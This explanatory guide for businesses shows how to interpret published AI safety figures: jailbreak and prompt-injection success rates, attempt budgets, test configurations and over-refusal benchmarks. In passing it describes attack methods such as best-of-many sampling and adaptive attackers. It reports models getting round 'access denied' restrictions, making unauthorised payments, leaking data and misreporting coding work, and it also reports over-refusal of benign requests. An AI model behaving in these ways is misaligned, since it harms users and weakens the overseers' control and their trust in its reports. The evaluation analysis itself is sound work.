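| Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts would have succeeded in practically all of them. About a fifth of the scenarios must therefore have been much harder than the rest. Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios, and the percentages here match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they are probably based on very few scenarios.

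The 0% would badly mislead an integrator whose assistant opens invoices in a desktop accounting program. The coding result may not hold even for coding, since attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios in Anthropic's later coding test. The newer model may be weaker, but it seems more likely that the later test was harder.

### A 392-attempt rate beside a one-attempt rate

Researchers have also compared jailbreak rates that allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one such comparison, in which Huang and colleagues tested two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B, an older open model. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

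The new method varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words, drawing 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per harmful request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. The rival method refined each attack over 500 steps but generated only one response from the final version. The new method's success rate is therefore for the best of 392 tries, compared with a single try for the rival method.

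Allowing 392 attempts can make a weak attack look strong. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the intermediate versions that the rival method produced.

They then ran their own experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, using the study's 100 requests and drawing 49 responses per request under each setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more requests had at least a small chance, so the average barely changed while repeated tries could succeed on more requests. Two configurations with the same one-attempt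 rate can therefore carry quite different risks from a persistent attacker.

In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B. They sent each request 50 times at a high temperature and achieved a success rate of 0.83. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods using about 50 attempts. The best had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts. A provider that reports resistance to a sophisticated attack should also report the success rate for plain requests repeated equally often.

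### Fixed attack lists and adaptive attackers

A static test runs the same fixed list of attacks against every model and is easy to repeat. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

Static tests also become less informative over time. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests for the same reason. A near-perfect score on an old test may show only that developers have learned to deal with old attacks.

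The origin of the prompts also affects the rate. OpenAI built its static jailbreak test for Astra from prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore to be expected. Part of Astra's lead reflects this choice of prompts, and an attacker who had practised on Astra might find different weaknesses.

OpenAI took a useful precaution by drawing half of the prompts in each set from a held-out attacker, one it had not used to generate training data. If Astra had only learned to recognise the attackers from its training, it should do worse on this half. A buyer should ask for separate results for the two halves, because a combined 90% could be the average of 99% on familiar attackers and 81% on the held-out one.

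OpenAI's multi-turn test is closer to a real attack because the attacker can probe the model, read its answers and change tactics over several messages. OpenAI scores the worst case over a budget of n attempts, so Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If every goal had a 5% chance of success per attempt, the pass rate would be 95% for one attempt, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty, with no change in the model. Each attempt is a whole conversation, so a buyer also needs to know how many messages it may contain.

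Testing models with conversations instead of single messages can change which one looks safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested a group of closed models both ways for Cisco, and the models ranked differently in the two tests.

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 variants, Sol, Terra and Luna, show a similar reversal between two injection tests. Against OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, TechRepublic gives success rates per attempt of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The attackers, scenarios and budgets differ, so we can't tell from these figures which difference reversed the order. An integrator choosing the cheapest safe variant could reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

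"Adaptive" also covers a range of attackers. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, applied what it had learned from attacking earlier models to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly against the test cases, which gave it a better chance than Shade of finding weaknesses specific to the test.

Testers can also give attackers advantages that real attackers lack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. Anthropic similarly says of its adaptive tests that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and that repeated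 attempts make detection more likely. A forger targeting accounting firms could learn more about the system by buying a subscription to the assistant and practising on it.

A count of attempts gives a quick message the same weight as a week of expert work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for the four models tested differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. An integrator can compare a cost in dollars with what a forger could gain, although these estimates are for weapons and hacking, not forged invoices.

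### Gray Swan's benchmark in two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, and both allow 15 attempts, but they used different sets of attacks. We therefore can't conclude from Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% that Astra is about four times as vulnerable.

| | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | OpenAI's card for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 |
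| When Gray Swan collected them | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
| Result for the new model | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Safeguards on the new model | None added | Enabled |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other. The additional attacks may be harder to resist, or the two companies may have tested Sol with different safeguards. Either way, the difference shows that the two columns are not on the same scale.

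We can still roughly compare Opus 5 with Astra by using Sol as a baseline. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was a little under a third. This suggests that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, but only if the change in attacks and set-up changed every model's rate by the same factor.

The selection of attacks can also disadvantage particular models. For the smaller set, Gray Swan and its partners chose attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks, so some of them were in effect made for it.

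### Gray Swan's tracker as a common yardstick

A buyer would do better with one tester who runs all the models. As of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has 78 model reports. According to UA.News, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate at 2.3%, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5% and Claude models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Small differences in the test are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

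The number of attempts still differs between the tracker's benchmarks. Gray Swan reports injection results for 15 attacks, but its headline results for chemical and biological misuse are for one attempt, so Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on chemical misuse can't be compared with Argon's 2.3% on injection. If attempts are independent, Neon's rate within 15 attempts could be from 5.7%, if attacks always succeed on a few goals and never on the others, to 59%, if all goals are equally hard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against this kind of misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so Neon's 15-attempt rate is probably above 5.7%.

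Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents an integrator from checking whether any of the attacks resemble a forged invoice. Privacy protects the benchmark only partly, because Gray Swan shared attack data from its earlier competition with the developers that took part. Those developers may have learned to resist the style of attack that Gray Swan's participants favour.

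Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers Gray Swan works for, and notes that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself and keeps editorial control over the findings. Google's models led the injection results, so the tracker does not obviously favour OpenAI. Still, a buyer with a lot at stake should look for a second tester.

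### Using a rate while attackers keep learning

Astra's 8.5% can't reflect attacks invented after the test, and attackers keep working after a provider publishes its system card. OpenAI published Astra's on September 3, 2026. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The earlier injection competition had offered $40,000.

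The integrator can still use the rate by matching the number of attempts to the kind of forger it expects. A forger who sends one invoice to each of 1,000 firms has one attempt per firm, so the one-attempt rate is the right figure. At Opus 5's one-attempt rate of 0.2%, about two firms would pay, whether the weaknesses are concentrated or spread out.

A forger who sends the same firm a new invoice every week makes 52 attempts in a year. Anthropic's figures stop at 15 attempts, but they are enough to bound the rate at 52. If the attempts are independent, each one adds no more to A(k) than the one before. Opus 5's rate rose by 1.8 percentage points between the first attempt and the fifteenth, or about 0.13 points per attempt. The other 37 attempts could therefore add at most about 4.8 points, so the rate after a year would be between 2.0% and roughly 7%.

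This range assumes that the forger keeps using attacks like those on Gray Swan's list. A forger who learns from failures, or copies a technique from the latest contest, could exceed 7%. The integrator should ask the provider how often it repeats the test with new attacks, and whether it retests the older model alongside the new one. Without that retest, a rise from 2% to 4% could mean a weaker model or better attackers. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates to their benchmark, which would make this comparison easier.

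The integrator can also limit the number of attempts to some extent. If the assistant holds all further invoices from a sender after one suspicious document, a forger with a single address may get two or three attempts instead of 52. A forger can open new addresses, but each one takes time, and an unfamiliar sender is a reason to check more closely. The integrator could also require a member of staff to phone the supplier before paying into a new account, so that a successful injection alone would not move the money.

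## Find out which system was tested

A published rate applies only to the configuration that was tested, meaning the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, how long it reasons before answering, and the safeguards around it. If the integrator holds suspicious invoices and phones suppliers before paying into a new account, a forger has to defeat a different system, which no published rate covers.

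An integrator usually uses a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send requests and receive answers. The provider's own customers use a finished product such as ChatGPT, which includes the provider's system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The provider may have tested the bare model, its own product or something in between, and the invoice assistant probably matches none of them.

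### Safeguards on or off

OpenAI ran Astra's main safety benchmarks and its own jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, to find out whether the model was safe enough by itself. It says production classifiers make it much harder to get harmful help. ChatGPT users should therefore get fewer unsafe answers to the same prompts than these results imply.

Other results in the same card come from different configurations. OpenAI kept its protections for under-18s on when it tested how Astra treats teenagers, and Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards enabled. In its tests for deceptive behaviour, OpenAI left out a standard prompt that all its own products include to prevent it. A company building a homework app on Astra couldn't rely on the under-18 scores unless its app had the same protections.

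We can work out roughly how safeguards change a rate. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a share f of harmful requests, and the safeguards stop a share c of those answers. Users then receive a harmful answer to

f(1 − c)

of harmful requests. If f is 4% and c is 75%, the result is 1%. The value of c has to come from a test on the harmful answers that the model actually gives. A classifier that catches 95% of all harmful requests may do much worse on these, since a disguise that fooled the model may fool the classifier too.

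Safeguards also block some acceptable requests. If the model declines a share o of acceptable requests, and the safeguards block a share b of the rest, the overall over-refusal rate is

o + b(1 − o).

With o at 0.1% and b at 1%, customers would meet about eleven times as many refusals as the test of the bare model suggested. A test without safeguards therefore tends to overstate how often customers will get harmful answers and understate how often they will get no answer.

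A general statement about safeguards may not apply to every result in a card. Anthropic states near the start of its card for Claude Opus 5 that its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. In the chapter on harmful requests, it says the results exclude production safeguards such as real-time checks and later monitoring. An integrator should look for the description closest to the figure it wants to quote.

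### The API and Claude.ai

In that chapter, Anthropic reports results for Opus 5 in two configurations: the API with no system prompt, and Claude.ai, its consumer chat product, with a nearly final version of the product's system prompt.

| Measure for Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Over-refusal of single benign requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
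| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately throughout | 69% | 90% |
| Child safety conversations handled appropriately throughout | 86% | 99% |
| Election integrity conversations handled appropriately throughout | 91% | 91% |

On single harmful requests, the model gave a harmful response 3.66% of the time on the API and 1.46% of the time on Claude.ai. An integrator that quoted the Claude.ai figure for an assistant without a comparable prompt could understate the rate of harmful responses by more than half. Claude.ai also had about five times as many over-refusals, although these were still rare.

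Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the system prompt for the gap. Before release, for example, it added instructions to avoid naming methods of suicide and to keep answers concise where appropriate. But the API figures combine runs with extended thinking on and off, whereas Opus 5 always has thinking on in Claude.ai, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the prompt alone.

The combined rate may also differ from the rate in the one mode an integrator uses. If both modes count equally, 96.34% could be the average of 98% with thinking and 94.68% without it. An integrator that turns thinking off to save money would need the lower figure.

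Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards when they use the API for products that may reach minors, people in distress or people with bad intentions. Claude.ai's system prompt is public, so the integrator could copy the relevant instructions, but it would still have to test the result because its own instructions about invoices might weaken the copied ones. The election figures also show that a safety prompt doesn't improve every score.

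### Asking before acting

One of OpenAI's tests for Astra is much closer to the invoice assistant's work. Models carried out tasks in workplace applications such as email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI made mistakes likely by using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complex permissions, but every task could be completed safely. A "misaligned outcome" was an unintended result such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data.

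OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
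| Data exfiltration (sending out private data) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The rate for unauthorised transactions can be higher than the overall rate only if OpenAI calculated it from a smaller set of tasks, presumably those in which a transaction was possible.

The policy helped Sol far more than Astra, so the benefit of upgrading depends on whether the integrator already has such a policy. In this test, switching from Sol to Astra would cut unauthorised transactions by about 31 percentage points without the policy, but by only about 3 points with it. Sol with the policy (7.4%) did nearly as well on transactions as Astra without it (6.8%), so an integrator could get most of the improvement by writing better instructions for the cheaper or older model it already uses. The pattern was different for leaks, where the policy left Astra's rate almost unchanged.

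OpenAI describes the version with the policy as the default for users. An integrator that writes its own instructions should check whether they include an equivalent policy before quoting the 3.0%.

### Reasoning effort and tools

Many models let the customer choose a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI reports several of its comparisons between Astra and Sol at maximum effort. In one test, the models met a restriction such as an "access denied" message, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also found that Astra's advantage on hallucinations was especially large at very low effort. An integrator that chooses low effort to process invoices quickly may therefore see a different gap between the two models from the one in the card.

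The tools a model is given can matter as much. When Anthropic gave its models the standard tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests and Sonnet 5 refused 92%. When the models had tools for operating a computer, Opus 5 refused 94% and Sonnet 5 refused 85%. The two tests also used different requests, so the tools may not explain why the models' order reversed. Even so, an integrator whose assistant operates a desktop accounting program should give more weight to the computer-use result.

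### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable has classifiers that pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifts some safeguards in Mythos, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers can use it.

Anthropic tested Fable and Mythos on harmful requests through the API, with no system prompt and no production safeguards. Fable's harmless response rate was 96.94% and Mythos's was 97.09%. We would expect results this close from one model tested twice. They don't show that the two products are equally safe, because the test left out the safeguards that make them different. Someone who asks Fable for help with a cyberattack may get an answer from Opus 4.8, while an approved Mythos user may get one from the stronger model.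 For the same reason, a buyer shouldn't assume that Fable can do everything Mythos does in a security test.

Safeguards can also depend on the model and the account. Anthropic designed Opus 5's safeguards to block nearly the same requests as Fable 5's, but Opus 5 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The same model could therefore have different refusal rates for two customers who send identical requests.

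### One name, several versions

A provider can also change a model without changing its name or safeguards. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, and replaced it on October 29 with a version meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its system cards, includes an addendum for that update.

The news site Infobae reports that, in this addendum, the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI gives these results only in a chart, so a customer can see that errors increased but has no exact figure to quote. An integrator using Luna should check the chart before relying on a press account.

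The update also lowered Luna's score on HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions, from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Its answers on that test became about 12% shorter on average. Shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors, so the change in length is unlikely to explain the extra errors.

Two versions of a model can be in use under one name at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 6 update, says that ChatGPT received new versions of Sol and Luna while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July versions. Similarly, when GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October, paid plans got GPT-6 Sol and free users got Luna, but the models behind Work and Codex stayed the same, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. "The model in ChatGPT" is therefore too vague for an integrator to tell whether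 the tested model is the one it uses.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, the web version of the card, Sol performed about as well as the previous ChatGPT model on all categories of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. With the update, OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to prevent graphic erotic material. An integrator would need to ask whether this safeguard also covers API requests.

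Comparison columns raise the same problem. OpenAI warns in Astra's card that the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched. If an integrator still uses the July version of Sol, the card may not show how much the integrator would gain by upgrading to Astra.

### Corrections after publication

Published figures can change even when the system doesn't. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. The card now gives Astra 58.3 on HealthBench and 64.7 on a version for clinicians, both adjusted for answer length. The correction notice doesn't give the old scores or describe the misconfiguration. Anyone who had copied a score before the correction would have to find an old copy of the page to see how much it had changed.

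Figures in launch announcements can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's blog post about Astra. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in copies saved between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m., 2% in a copy from 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the time Fortune published its article. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore about a third of Sol's in the first and last versions, but about a fifth in between. An integrator that copied the 2% into a sales document would have quoted less than half the rate OpenAI later restored.

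The integrator should save a dated copy of any page it quotes and check for corrections before using the figure again.

### Compare the configuration with your own

Before applying a published rate to its own product, an integrator should match these facts:

| Fact | What to find out about the test | What to check in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version or release date, not just the name | Which version the API returns, and whether the provider can replace it without notice |
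| System prompt | None, the provider's own, or one written for the test | The full instructions, including any rules on asking for approval |
| Reasoning | The effort setting, and whether the rate combines several settings | The setting used for ordinary invoices |
| Tools | What the model could read and do | Access to email, the accounting program and payments |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and how the test counted blocked requests | Which ones cover API requests, and which the integrator has added |
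| Access | General users, approved users or flagged users | The account's access level |
| Date | When the provider published the figure and last corrected it | When the integrator copied it |

If something important differs, the best solution is to rerun the test on the integrator's own configuration. It helps to try to reproduce the published figure with the provider's configuration first. If the result doesn't match, the integrator may have set up the test incorrectly, or the provider may have, as OpenAI did with HealthBench. Once the figures roughly agree, the integrator can switch to its own prompt, settings, tools and safeguards. Changing these one at a time takes longer but shows which of them affect the rate.

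The integrator should test the invoice assistant with a copy of the accounting program that can't move real money. It should repeat the test when the provider releases a new version and when its own staff edit the system prompt, since the difference between Claude.ai and the API shows how much a prompt may matter.

An integrator can fairly easily run public tests such as HealthBench with its assistant's own prompt and tools. Many safety tests use private prompts, however, so the integrator would have to ask the provider to run them on that configuration, and the provider may refuse to do this for a small customer. If it refuses, a failure rate measured without safeguards can still serve as a cautious estimate for the same model with safeguards, provided that the rest of the configuration and the kind of requests are similar. This doesn't work for over-refusal, which safeguards tend to increase.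 A low failure rate measured with safeguards also offers little reassurance to an integrator that runs the model without them.

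## Find out where the prompts came from

A test of exactly the right configuration can still give a misleading rate if its prompts are unlike the requests that customers send. Test prompts come from five main sources:

| Source of the prompts | Usual effect on the rate | What the rate can stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or outside experts write them | Recent models get near-perfect scores on plain requests | The topics and phrasings the writers thought of |
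| A model generates them | Depends on the style the tester asked for | Requests in that style |
| The provider samples its own traffic | Close to the real rate for that product | The same product with similar users |
| The provider selects past failures | Raises error rates, especially for the model that failed | Known hard cases |
| The tester takes a public benchmark | Tends to flatter newer models, which may have trained on it | That list of prompts |

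Some tests combine two of these. OpenAI's production benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra, for example, use real conversations, but only ones that earlier models handled badly.

### Handwritten and generated prompts

Anthropic used both kinds of prompt to test Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its standard test had 6,000 handwritten prompts, but recent models were getting nearly all of them right, so it generated another 140,000, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign in each of 14 policy areas. It also varied the style, making harmful requests less explicit and giving benign ones an academic framing or a long justification.

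The table shows how often each model refused benign prompts in English.

| Model | Handwritten prompts | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |

Opus 4.6 came last on the handwritten prompts and first on the generated ones. Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on the handwritten prompts but refused about one in 12 of the generated ones.

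According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a very detailed justification as an attempt to deceive it. In one example, a medical student spends several paragraphs describing an upcoming presentation, then asks which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined and Opus 4.6 answered. The two prompt sets differed in topic as well as style, since the generated set had no prompts about high-yield explosives, a topic on which Opus 4.6 is more cautious.

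An integrator should therefore consider how its customers write. If a bookkeeper types only "how do people fake invoices?", the prompt resembles those in the handwritten set. If the bookkeeper first explains the firm's audit, the client and the reason for asking, the prompt is closer to the generated set, and Sonnet 4.5 would have been more likely to refuse it.

### Conversations chosen because a model failed

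OpenAI introduced its production benchmarks because its standard tests had become too easy for recent models. It warns that neither these benchmarks nor its hallucination test on user-flagged conversations gives an error rate for ordinary use. It gives similar warnings about its tests for under-18s and about a test of whether models misreport their coding work. For the coding test, it picked tasks likely to elicit dishonesty.

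Choosing test prompts because an earlier model failed on them can greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 2% of the same 100,000 conversations, and half of the conversations where the old model fails also trip up the new one. Users flag all 2,000 of the old model's errors, and the provider builds a test from them. The new model will get 1,000 of the 2,000 wrong, an error rate of 50%, although its rate in ordinary use is 2%.

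Such a figure can't support a promise about traffic, but it can be used to compare models on hard cases. The buyer should still ask whose failures went into the test. In this example, the old model would have a 100% error rate if it repeated its answers, so the new model would appear to have halved the error rate without being any better overall. The hallucination test's second measure, the count of repeated errors, favours the new model even more, because every flagged error originally came from the old model. The comparison is fairest when neither model supplied any of the failures.

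Users also miss some errors. A user who doesn't know the right tax rate won't flag a wrong one, so the test may contain mostly errors that were easy to notice.

Sampling traffic at random avoids these problems, but the sample represents only the product it came from. OpenAI simulated Astra on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI considers this result more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it, because outside customers use Codex differently.

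An integrator has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it samples requests from a pilot with three large accounting firms, the rate it measures may not hold for sole traders who photograph crumpled receipts.

### The mix of topics

A test normally covers several categories of request, and the overall rate is the weighted sum of the rates in each:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Here r is the rate in a category, w is the category's share of the test, and the shares add up to 1. A provider that changes the shares or adds a category will change R, even if the model stays the same.

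This happened when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model offered only to selected partners. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the gap almost entirely to a new category on illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. On the generated prompts, which don't cover these substances, the models were almost level at 99.14% and 99.19%.

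The models differed by more than 20 percentage points in the new category but by only 1.43 points overall. If the category accounts for the whole gap, its weight was at most about 7%. A company building a chatbot for an addiction charity would care much more about the 25% than about the 97.84%.

Opus 4.6's score also changed, from 99.64% in its own card to 99.27% in the card for Mythos Preview, so its failure rate roughly doubled from 0.36% to 0.73%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its tests.

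With a rate for each category, an integrator can replace the provider's weights with its own. In this invented example, the provider reports over-refusal on benign requests that touch on sensitive topics:

| Topic | Over-refusal rate | Share of the provider's prompts | Share of the integrator's sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forged documents | 6% | 5% | 60% |
| Personal data | 2% | 10% | 35% |
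| Weapons | 0.2% | 35% | 0% |
| Drugs and self-harm | 0.1% | 50% | 5% |
| Overall | | 0.62% | 4.3% |

The provider would publish 0.62%, but the integrator should expect the assistant to refuse about 4.3% of its customers' acceptable requests on these topics. The difference comes almost entirely from requests about fraud, which accountants often need to discuss.

Most requests to the invoice assistant aren't sensitive. If one in 50 acceptable requests is, and the assistant wrongly refuses 4.3% of those and none of the others, it will wrongly refuse about 0.09% of all acceptable requests. The integrator could use the 4.3% to judge whether auditors will find the assistant annoying, and the 0.09% to estimate how many complaints its help desk will get.

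Reweighting assumes that the rate within each category carries over. If the provider's fraud prompts are mostly about romance scams, the 6% may be wrong for forged invoices. Reweighting also gives most of the weight to a category in which the provider may have run few prompts, which would make the new estimate less certain.

### Languages

The same formula applies to languages. Anthropic tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Its overall figures for Opus 4.6 match a simple average of the results in those seven languages, so English counts for a seventh of the overall figure, even for an integrator whose customers write only in English.

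| Opus 4.6 | All seven languages | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal of benign requests | 0.71% | 0.39% | 1.09% | 1.11% |
| Failure on harmful requests | 0.73% | 1.63% | 0.29% | 0.41% |

For customers writing in English, the overall figures overstate over-refusal and understate harmful responses by more than half. Language also affects comparisons between models. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on harmful requests is 1.43 points across all languages but 0.73 points in English.

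The test gives no figure for German or Spanish. An integrator serving German firms would have to translate a sample of prompts and ask a native speaker to check that the benign ones still sound benign.

### Why one model has rates of 0.71% and 33%

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of benign requests, but the leaderboard on the *RefusalBench* page, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, puts the model's refusal rate on benign prompts at 33%. A buyer should find out what the prompts were and what counted as a refusal in each test before deciding that one of the figures must be wrong.

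*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set repeats the same task with different target proteins. The benign version uses a human protein with no biosecurity warning in the source database, and the other two use proteins from progressively more dangerous organisms, or toxins. One benign prompt is a request for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein that some cancer drugs target, and for the steps to design it. Anthropic's benign prompts cover around 15 policy topics, including discrimination and weapons.

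Weidener and colleagues sent each benign prompt five times, for 235 responses per model. A 33% refusal rate is therefore about 78 refusals. Three judge models classified each response by majority vote. The leaderboard combines direct refusals with indirect ones, in which the model deflects the request or answers a narrower one.

The paper defines its main measure inconsistently. In the methods section, the measure includes direct refusals and non-responsive answers, but in the results section it includes direct and indirect refusals. This probably matters little, because indirect refusals and non-responsive answers each made up only a little over 1% of all responses.

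A more important choice was to count any response blocked by a content filter as a refusal, without sending it to the judges. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the high refusal rates for Claude models are best understood as a property of Anthropic's API, including its filters, and not of the models. They point out that 99.8% of Claude's refusals carry the reason code "safety_policy". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scoring rule automatically gave that code to filtered responses.

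A second experiment supports their conclusion better. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of the tasks. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models tested. We would expect this if a filter blocked the requests to Claude regardless of the system prompt.

In a separate study of biology agents, Wintermute et al. (2026) gave 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and the most common trigger was again a filter, applied by the provider's API before the agent began to reason. Many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as tasks that concealed a real hazard.

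Anthropic's 0.71% was probably measured without such filters. In the same card, Anthropic says it ran its tests of longer conversations without production safeguards such as its classifiers for biological and other weapons. The 0.71% and the 33% differ in topic and probably also in configuration, and we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

A 33% refusal rate on just 2% of Anthropic's benign prompts would account for 0.66 percentage points of the 0.71% total. Anthropic's test must therefore contain very few requests that its configuration refused as often as RefusalBench's configuration refused protein design requests.

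A biotechnology company should give more weight to the 33% for Opus 4.6, and should check the figure for the exact version it uses, since the leaderboard gives 77% for Opus 4.7. A model can be cautious without refusing this many benign prompts. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused only 3% of them, and it refused every attempt in a separate test of clearly dangerous requests. An accounting firm should look for categories closer to its own work before using either figure for Opus 4.6.

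### Prompts with the wrong label

RefusalBench labels a prompt "benign" based on a database entry for the protein, which is at least a clear rule. Its most dangerous tier is harder to label. The leaderboard treats a higher refusal rate on this tier as better, and Opus 4.6 scores 100%. But Weidener and colleagues deliberately gave these prompts a legitimate research context. One asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which might be the first step towards an antidote. A toxicologist could reasonably call a refusal here an over-refusal.

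Other benchmarks include prompts labelled harmful that break no policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large providers. The set includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for how paid adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable.

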